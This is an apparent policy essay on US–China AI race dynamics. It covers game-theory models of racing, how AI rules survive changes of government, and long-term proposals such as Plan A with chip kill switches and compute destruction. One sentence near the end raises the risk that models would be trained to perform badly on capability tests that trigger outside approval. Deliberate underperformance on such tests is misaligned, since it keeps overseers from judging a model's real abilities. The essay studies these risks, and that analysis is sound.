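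If *q* is the chance that South slows, slowing is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to North, and racing is worth 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is two-thirds, so slowing is the better choice for either side if it is more than two-thirds sure the other will slow. At 60 percent, slowing is worth 2.2 and racing 2.3, so North races even though it would prefer that both slow.

### How dangerous must racing be?

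Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, worked out when one game turns into the other. In their model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most or all of the economic and military work that takes human thought. The winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*. If either country rushes, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that holds back while its rival rushes still has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

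(0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *L*) > *c*.

If winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 1.6, so the two countries can settle on restraint only if the shared cost exceeds that.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence becomes more dangerous as the potential military advantage grows. A state has the most reason to race if superintelligence would let it defeat every other military, but in that case a rival also has the most reason to attack first, and losing control of the system would be deadliest. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state is better off holding back if it can trust the others to do the same.

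Their example shows how much Washington would have to trust China to hold back. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, it will build. Leaving aside any benefit from winning, it would hold back only if it put the chance of China building below 10 percent.

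An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for a pause to become stable. The threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. One reader objected that leaders don't weigh outcomes on behalf of humanity. Someone who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing and death might value winning so much that they would accept a much higher risk.

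A small gap between rivals makes restraint harder. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and varies how far one state leads the other. Each state is most tempted to race when the two are nearly level. With a larger gap, a leader who fears catastrophe may pause while the state behind keeps racing. The paper finds only limited room for a moratorium at present, though more as governments come to see loss of control as a greater harm. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, so the two countries are probably close to the nearly level case, where the temptation to race is strongest.

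States that choose every year whether to race can sustain cooperation more easily, because they can punish cheating by racing again the next year. But Abraham and colleagues argue that the game ends once somebody builds AGI, so the threat of future punishment weakens as AGI gets closer. The threat also works only if each state can detect the other's cheating. If they are right, governments that wait for clearer evidence of danger may find an agreement harder to keep by the time they have that evidence.

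### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing AI teams would give up to win. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone's payoff is 0.

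A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

They solved the model for three levels of knowledge. When *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

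| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than skimping on safety. In that case, a larger group of teams is more likely to include a very able one that can win safely.

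Knowledge about rivals is dangerous because a leading team that sees a rival close behind has to rush. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, when all abilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), it accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving *e* cuts the risk for two fully informed teams from 42 to 23 percent. The researchers therefore favour merging teams and building trust between them.

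AI developers today are closest to the bottom row of the table, since they publish test scores and anyone can look up the rankings. In the model, the danger comes from knowing rivals' *abilities*, so proposals to put outside evaluators in every company wouldn't necessarily add to it. An evaluator could report on a company's precautions without revealing how good its next AI system is, which would probably build trust without adding much pressure.

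The model is better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size, so its percentages are not forecasts. In the model, there is one race with one winner, every team dislikes every other equally, and the teams know exactly how much risk they take. The teams cannot sign an agreement or learn from an accident, whereas real developers release AI models every few months and saw what happened at Hugging Face. Abraham and colleagues add that the model leaves out why countries invest in the race at all.

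### Which game do Washington and Beijing think they are in?

American leaders mostly talk as if racing is always worthwhile. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). In July, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) had argued in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* against negotiating any limits. The NonZero Newsletter complained that younger American foreign-policy experts seemed uninterested even in discussing cooperation with China.

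Some of the talk about an AI race with China benefits the people who engage in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies used China to argue against regulation and for public money. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the American AI Action Plan. In 2017, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

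The US government's conduct fits a race to superintelligence less well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a government determined to win such a race would hardly let Nvidia sell H200 chips to its rival. David Sacks has described winning as getting the world to run on American technology. Someone who sees AI as this kind of contest for customers has little reason to fear a shared catastrophe, so for them the cost *c* in the RAND model is close to zero.

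China's government appears to have different goals. Transformer reports that China's AI Plus policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 commits China only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Officials have not pooled the country's chips, as a state project to build AGI would require. *The Bitter Lessons*, from OpenAI's Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a Chinese strategy of focusing on robotics and following closely behind American models. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

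Transformer and Rendall and colleagues are probably right about the Chinese government's stated priorities, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Transformer's article draws on a paper that Rendall and colleagues also cite, so the two accounts aren't independent. Public documents would not reveal a secret project, and a country short of chips might behave much the same whether or not it wanted to race. Some Chinese companies clearly do want to. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used his announcement to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

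Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay shows how hard it is to build trust. Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation, but he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines for making them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's foreign ministry objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei's two requests are consistent if the aim is to slow down without falling behind. To Beijing, though, they look like a request that China slow down while America keeps its lead, and anyone who reads them that way will not be two-thirds sure that America will hold back.

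Describing AI development as a race can also help start one. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the Action Plan's opening line about global dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The incident channel that Trump and Xi have since agreed to might rebuild a little confidence. For now, the two governments disagree about what the race is for, and so about what either would gain by slowing down.

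### The case against a single plan

Some people would oppose a common plan even if every rival would sign it, because it could put too much power in one place. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence able to defeat other countries could also overpower their own. A project leader or a few security officials could stage a coup that no court or legislature could stop. Rendall and colleagues object to an American monopoly for the same reason. These arguments concern national projects, but a single worldwide project could be worse, since no outside rival would be left to resist whoever took it over.

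This is a much better argument against building superintelligence in one place than against a shared limit on training. Inspectors can enforce a limit without owning a powerful model. They would still need oversight, because an agency that could shut down data centers anywhere would have considerable power over the economy.

A common plan can also spread a mistake worldwide. The Montreal Protocol's phase-out of CFCs, for example, pushed manufacturers everywhere towards hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate. The parties later used the same treaty, with its regular expert reviews, to correct this. AI rules could go out of date much faster. A worldwide cap on the computing power used in training would permit more capable models every year as algorithms improved. A plan for AI would therefore need more frequent reviews and a quicker way to change its limits.

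The antitrust writer Matt Stoller worries about who would write the plan. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), he considers letting the people who build AI decide how society governs them a more immediate danger than the doomsday scenarios. With one global regulator, established companies would have only one body to win over, and newcomers could not escape its rules by moving to another country. But companies already write many of their own rules without a global plan, so rejecting a plan would not solve this problem.

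### Many authorities instead of one

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, developed an alternative known as polycentric governance, in which many authorities, large and small, make rules independently while overlapping and learning from one another. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found that local users often managed them well without a single owner or central government in charge. The lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, users who monitored one another and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences. She later argued that cities, regions and countries could start cutting greenhouse gas emissions without waiting for a global treaty.

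AI governance is already somewhat decentralized, with separate rules in California, Brussels and Beijing. If one authority makes a mistake, the others don't have to copy it. They can also compare results, which a single regulator couldn't do.

Ostrom's examples differ from frontier AI in how much harm one actor can do before others respond. A fisherman who takes too many fish does limited damage, and his neighbours have time to notice and punish him. A developer that lost control of a sufficiently capable system might harm everyone before any penalty applied. Rendall and colleagues relate this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines what happens to the others.

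The curse can arise even if no developer is reckless. Suppose ten developers each build a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging its own model safe. The chance that at least one of them releases a dangerous model is then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Giving each developer its own regulator would help only if every regulator were very reliable.

Overlapping authorities can make it less likely that a dangerous model is approved. If three independent authorities must all approve the same model, and each misses the danger 10 percent of the time, all three miss it only once in a thousand cases. The real figure would be worse, because evaluators tend to use the same tests and so miss the same things. Many authorities can therefore handle a risk that one developer imposes on everyone, but only if several of them have a veto over each developer. At present,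 each authority mostly supervises only its own companies. Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento, for example, have no say over a model that a Chinese company trains and uses in China.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose another way of doing without a common plan. They argue that the United States should make itself resilient to whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace. Better defences would be useful in almost any future, and the country could build them without anyone else's permission. They work best against damage that a country can survive and repair, such as the damage from a cyberattack, and would be of little use against a system that people could no longer stop.

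Safety research can also spread without a plan. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that learned how to prevent this would have good reason to share the method. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, sharing a safety method helps only if the recipient uses it, and a developer in a close race might skip one that would delay it by several months.

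Most AI problems, including fraud, privacy and harm to children, don't need a single plan, and many authorities will probably handle them better than one would. But for the few risks that one developer can impose on everybody, states need a common minimum standard that applies to every frontier developer. The United States and China could agree on one first, since they have most of the world's AI compute.

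## What happens to a long-term plan when governments change?

Even a minimum standard for frontier developers would have to outlast the leaders who agreed to it, and the record so far is poor. Most American AI policy has depended on decisions a president could make alone, and presidents have reversed such decisions both after elections and in the middle of a term. The policies that lasted were mostly ones that both parties wanted or that had already funded factories.

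### Why promises fail

A promise can fail even if the same people stay in office and want the same things. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one example, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams or levees there. But once people have built houses, the best course is to protect them, and people who expect this build anyway. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the policy that was best when the government announced it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

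A deal on chips could fail if one side has to keep its promise years after the other. Suppose Washington offers to sell China better chips in 2031 if China admits inspectors to its data centers in 2027. By 2031 the inspectors will have learned what they needed to know, and Washington would gain little from keeping the promise beyond a good reputation. Beijing can foresee that in 2027 and refuse. An election in between weakens the offer further, because a new president may care less about a political opponent's promise.

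The political scientist George Tsebelis explains in *Veto Players* (2002) why some policies survive a change of government. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, the law on AI is at 5, the president prefers 2 and Congress prefers 8. Any change would leave one of them worse off, so the law stays at 5. If voters then elect a president who prefers 7, both would gain from a stricter law, and it will probably end up between 7 and 8. A policy is therefore safest when several players with different views must all agree to change it. A player whose views lie between those of two others adds no protection.

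In the United States, the number of veto players depends on the legal form of the policy.

| Form | Who must agree to adopt it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | The next president |
| Agency rule | The agency, usually after public comment | The agency, or officials who stop enforcing it |
| Statute | House, Senate and president | House, Senate and president |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president |

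Treaties are harder to adopt than statutes but easier to leave. In 1979 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan. Later presidents left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles without a vote in Congress. In January 2026, President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Good Authority's *Good to know* explains that a country can withdraw without the other members' consent.

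### How often governments reverse themselves

*Executive action that lasts*, a study in the *Journal of Public Policy*, finds that about 74 percent of the nearly 6,500 executive orders that presidents issued between 1937 and January 2021 were never revoked. Presidents later revoked 21 percent of the orders whose results are hard to undo, such as selling land or releasing secret documents, and 30 percent of those that set rules or ask for recommendations.

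The researchers also estimated an average 11 percent chance that a president revokes an order in the next full term. The chance was about 4.5 points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 6.6 points lower if the results were hard to undo. The average probably understates the risk to a prominent AI order, because the sample includes thousands of orders that nobody cared about enough to revoke. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017), an earlier study of the same question, found that policy disagreement between presidents helps explain which orders last.

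Most AI orders are easy to reverse because they tell officials to write guidance, collect reports or draft plans. *Persistent unilateral action* offers a more hopeful theory that a president acting alone can strengthen the groups that benefit from a policy and soften opposition before an opponent takes office. For an AI rule, those groups might be evaluators with contracts and companies that have already spent money on compliance. These groups need time to form, and a rule issued at the end of a term doesn't give them enough.

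Averell Schmidt built a dataset of all treaties registered with the United Nations and found that, in the seven years after a state left a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with that state. Schmidt argues that the drop comes from the members' own experience of the withdrawal, and a case study of France's exit from a NATO agreement on the status of forces supports the argument. A drop of that size might worry a small country, but it would hardly stop an American president from leaving an AI treaty if they thought it was making the country lose its lead in AI.

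Agreements can survive a member's departure. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* examined withdrawals between 1815 and 2014 and found that one member's exit generally does not end an organisation, although the risk rises with the share of members that leave. Powerful regional states often returned, in many cases after reforms. United Nations University's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) advises members not to treat an announced exit as final.

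If the United States left an agreement to limit AI training, the remaining members would govern only about a quarter of the world's AI compute. If it rejoined four years later, several generations of models would already have been developed. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* distinguishes pragmatic exits from principled ones, in which a state rejects the norm behind the treaty. An administration that opposes any global governance of AI would be making a principled exit, so reforming the agreement might not bring the country back.

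### What Washington kept and what it dropped

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests, and it gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring the reports every quarter, but it never finished the rule. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to identify actions taken under the order that hindered American leadership in AI and to suspend, revise or rescind them.

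Some of Biden's administrative arrangements lasted longer than his rules for developers. In April 2025 the Trump White House told agencies to keep the chief AI officers that Biden had made them appoint. Trump also replaced Biden's order on building AI data centers on federal land with his own, which had much the same aim.

The Trump administration kept the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up in November 2023 to test frontier models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center still tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, but it now pays more attention to foreign models and to America's competitive position.

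Biden's Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before he left office. It let 18 close allies buy American AI chips with few restrictions, capped sales to most other countries, and kept the existing barriers against China and Russia. Companies would have had to comply from May 15, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. That same week, American companies announced large chip deals in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A later president who wanted to restore the caps would have to overcome opposition from those companies and their customers.

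Chip sales to China changed direction more often, and most of the turns came within a single administration.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden blocks sales of Nvidia's best AI chips |
| October 2023 | Biden extends the block to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits |
| April 2025 | Trump requires a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next attempt at a chip for China |
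| July–August 2025 | Trump allows the H20, then asks for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump allows the much stronger H200, for 25 percent |
| November 2026 | Trump restricts the rental of chips to Chinese companies abroad |

The US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and approved them three months later, without an election or even a change of commerce secretary. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. About six weeks later, it suspended the change for a year as part of a truce with China. Beijing could not have anticipated either reversal by following American elections.

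### Three British prime ministers

The tone of British AI policy has shifted with each prime minister, but its legal basis has hardly changed. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper in March 2023 that left AI to existing regulators, then hosted the Bletchley summit and set up the world's first government institute for testing frontier models. Keir Starmer's Labour Party won power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the promised law never came. In January 2025 Starmer adopted a plan to build data centers and spread AI through public services, and the next month his government declined to sign the Paris summit statement.

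Days after the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious threats, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test the leading companies' models.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham talks much more about people losing control of AI than his party colleague Starmer did, but he has also put off a dedicated law. Under all three leaders, testing has depended on developers' consent.

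Britain's plans for a supercomputer were less steady. Sunak's government promised £800 million in October 2023 for a national machine in Edinburgh. Starmer's government shelved the project in August 2024 as an unfunded commitment. The same government revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million, so a change of government explains only the first reversal.

### A Democratic Congress facing a veto

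Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, giving them at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Associated Press, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026) and at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026). The new members take office in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) calls their AI plans a sharp shift from the outgoing Republican Congress, which mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it.

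Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need votes from at most 32 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate. They would need six Republican senators to send him most bills, unless the new Senate changes the rule requiring 60 votes to advance them. In his first term, Congress overrode one of his ten vetoes, on the annual defence bill.

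AI is one of the likelier subjects for such a coalition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes several bills with support from both parties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would let three senior federal officials step in if a system were causing harm. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards body write guidelines for identifying and monitoring AI agents. But Republicans are far from united. Republican senator John Kennedy proposed an emergency shutdown requirement in September 2026, and the Senate blocked it.

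In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute sees the veto as a reason to compromise and expects only light rules aimed at core concerns to survive it. That seems a fair forecast for 2027. Trump has signed a narrow AI law before, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

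Without the president's signature, Democrats can refuse to pass the White House proposal that would stop states regulating AI development, call company executives to testify, and reject nominees in the Senate. They can also attach AI measures to spending or defence bills that would be politically difficult for him to veto. The election gave them the power to block legislation, but not to set a national policy against his wishes. The next chance for one party to hold both the presidency and Congress comes with the 2028 elections.

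### Three elections and thirteen doublings

Suppose a plan is meant to run until 2040 and has a 70 percent chance of surviving each American presidential election, in 2028, 2032 and 2036. Its chance of surviving all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. To have an even chance of lasting until 2040, it would need about a 79 percent chance of surviving each election.

The 70 percent figure is only an illustration. The calculation assumes that each election is an independent test with the same odds, that nothing else can end the plan, and that no later president revives it. Independence is doubtful, because surviving one election is evidence that a plan is sturdy. If a plan is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 95 percent chance of surviving each election, or fragile, with a 45 percent chance, its chance of surviving the first election is still 70 percent. But after each survival the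 chance rises, to 79 percent at the second election and 86 percent at the third, and the chance of surviving all three becomes 47 percent. Reversals between elections, like those on chips, would lower that figure.

AI may change more over a presidential term than the government does. METR tracks AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held for a 48-month presidential term, the time horizon would double about 13 times, growing roughly 10,000-fold. The best public models, which now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, would by the end of the term manage tasks that take one person more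 than a century of full-time work.

That calculation assumes that the pace holds for four years and that the scale is still meaningful for a century-long task. The result also depends heavily on the pace. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an earlier estimate of about seven months per doubling for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, time horizons would double just under seven times in a term, growing about 116-fold to a year and a half of full-time work.

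*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks. The doubling time for AI time horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples don't always represent equal progress.

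AI use inside companies gives more reason for doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgement, and its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

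The 10,000-fold figure is therefore a poor forecast of what AI will do in offices and laboratories. But even at the slower rate, a limit written for today's models would be badly out of date within one term. A plan that survived all three elections unchanged could still fail because it no longer fitted the technology.

### What lasted, in Washington and Beijing

Biden and Trump agreed on more AI policy than their speeches suggest. Both kept Nvidia's best chips from China, wanted more data centers and chip factories in the US, and had a government body test frontier models with the developers' consent. Biden also left in place the two main executive orders on AI from Trump's first term.

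The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, is the clearest case of a policy that survived a hostile president. Trump called it "horrible" in March 2025 and asked Congress to get rid of it. Congress kept it, and companies were already building factories with the money. That August, his administration converted Intel's unpaid grants into a government stake of about 10 percent in the company.

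Nearly everything on that list helps America build AI or keeps AI from a rival. The rules that placed duties on American developers fared much worse. This pattern is discouraging for a plan to limit frontier AI, though it is based on only two presidents.

China's policies can also change abruptly, even though it has no competitive elections and looks steadier. Xi Jinping has led the country since 2012, and its 2017 AI strategy still sets goals for 2030. But in July 2021 Beijing banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, destroying most of a large industry. In December 2022 it abandoned its "zero-COVID" controls within weeks, after defending them for almost three years. Its draft rules on generative AI, from April 2023, would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, three months later, required them only to take effective steps to improve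 its accuracy. Xi will turn 87 in 2040 and has no publicly named successor. A plan that runs until then would probably have to survive a change of leader in China too, at an unknown date.

Zero-COVID also supports the case for elections. Chinese citizens could not vote out the officials who kept the policy after its harm had become obvious, and it ended after street protests and the spread of a more infectious variant. Any AI plan written in 2026 will contain mistakes, and a new government has less reason to defend them. Critics of the Diffusion Rule, some of them in allied countries that faced caps, would say its quick end corrected one such mistake. But voters can correct only the mistakes they notice and survive, so elections are a weaker safeguard against a sudden loss of control over AI than against a badly drafted export rule.

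### Ways to make a plan last

The most obvious way to protect a plan is to put it in a statute, which a new president can't repeal alone. But a president can decline to enforce it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban from January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the deadline for a year, until a joint venture took over the business. An AI statute would be harder to set aside if states or injured people could also sue developers under it.

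Independent agencies are the standard answer to time inconsistency, the problem that governments later have reasons to abandon their own plans. Legislators let central bankers set interest rates because central bankers don't have to win the next election, so their promises about inflation are more believable. An AI regulator could have similar protection, with long terms and a rule that the president may dismiss its members only for misconduct. American law no longer offers much assurance that such a rule would hold. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer and competition regulator, without giving the cause that its founding statute requires. That September, the Supreme Court allowed one of the dismissals to take effect.

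Treaties can discourage members from leaving, and a long notice period gives the other members time to respond. The usual notice period of one year would be short for AI. At the current pace measured by METR, the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people, grows about tenfold in twelve months. A state that gave notice could therefore be far ahead by the time its former partners were released from their own obligations.

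An automatic trigger removes the need for a new decision each time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any member start a process to restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it, and a single permanent member could block that vote. The trigger could not save the deal, which the United States left in 2018, but it did preserve the penalty. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although all three countries had changed leaders since signing.

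An AI agreement could use the same device to require outside approval once models reached a set level of ability. Nobody can measure ability precisely, but rapid progress limits how much a measurement error would change the timing. If time horizons were wrong by a factor of 2.3, a trigger based on them would come about four months early or late at the current pace. A larger danger is that developers would train their models to do badly on the test.

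The research on executive orders also suggests doing things that are hard to undo. A president who had inspectors install monitoring equipment in large data centers would leave it for the next president to use, and it might outlast an order telling companies to file reports. Developers can do the same, since every data center they finish makes a later limit on computing more expensive.

### Should a government bind its successors?

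Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. His objection to binding later generations applies strongly to AI. A plan that later voters could not change would give today's officials, and the companies advising them, power over people who know far more about the technology. It would also tempt any party that expected to lose an election to lock in its preferences before the vote.

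British constitutional doctrine holds that no Parliament can bind the next one. A 2011 law required two-thirds of members of Parliament to approve most early elections. In 2019, after failing to get that majority, the government passed a short new law by a simple majority and held the election.

The case for binding future governments rests on decisions they could not reverse. A government can constrain its successors by permitting something as well as by forbidding it. A later majority can lift a limit on training, but it cannot recall weights that a developer has already published. This is a reason to make inspections and limits hard to abolish in a moment of rivalry, while letting elected governments regularly revise the numbers in them.

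## What complete plans have been proposed, and could they last?

No government has published a plan for limiting AI over decades, but researchers and campaigners have. Their proposals range from approaching superintelligence more slowly to stopping well short of it. To last, each plan would have to survive a new government in a signatory country wanting to withdraw.

### Plan A: superintelligence in 2040

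The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which the AI Futures Project announced in July 2026. It is a scenario in which the policies are recommendations and the events that follow from them are forecasts. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors and a former OpenAI researcher, explained its four principles in a long interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

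1. Buy time. Governments forbid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.
2. Make research public. Companies publish their training methods and live logs of their research data centers, but customers' conversations stay private.
3. Spread AI widely. Companies in several countries reach the frontier, so that nobody has a monopoly.
4. Keep progress reversible. If the deal collapses, governments destroy the data centers built since it began.

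Each country first declares its chips and stops new training for about six months. Engineers use that time to adapt existing data centers so that they can run models but not train large ones. Training then resumes in new data centers that outsiders can monitor. Later in the 2030s, development stops again once AI outperforms the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment, and the pause can continue indefinitely if they don't solve it.

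Life during the slowdown would still change very fast. In the scenario, the economy nearly doubles in a year by 2033, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work, with a public dividend replacing wages. Its authors think something like Plan A has a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies. If China saw an alarming experiment in an American company's logs, it would complain, bargain or threaten. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that case-by-case bargaining with full transparency would still be much better than the present situation. That may be true, but the deal would still lack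 a precise shared goal, so governments would know exactly what a company had done without having agreed whether it was allowed.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the United States and China would sign. China would get American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment. Kokotajlo answers this kind of objection by saying that the United States would keep its lead in computing, and that China probably already gets much of the research through leaks, copying and spying. His answer would be less convincing if American companies improved their security, which is also part of the plan.

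### How compute destruction would work

A pause on AI research becomes more dangerous to break as the world builds more chips. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away with the chips available in 2033. The plan would address this with "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each side destroy the other's new data centers without starting a war.

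Under one method, American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. Under the other, the United States would build its new data centers in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's sites, though the staff would presumably wreck the chips first. Kokotajlo wants either step to be so damaging that governments would take it only against something they feared more, and would settle lesser disputes with tariffs and ordinary diplomacy.

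Under Plan A, both governments would have to insist that chips have kill switches. A much milder form of this technical method has already met resistance. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained tracking and remote shut-off features. Nvidia denied it and argued publicly that chips should never have kill switches.

Tom Davidson made the most serious criticism in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood piling up in a city that is trying to keep out fire. In the scenario, the world's AI compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. *Plan A* estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

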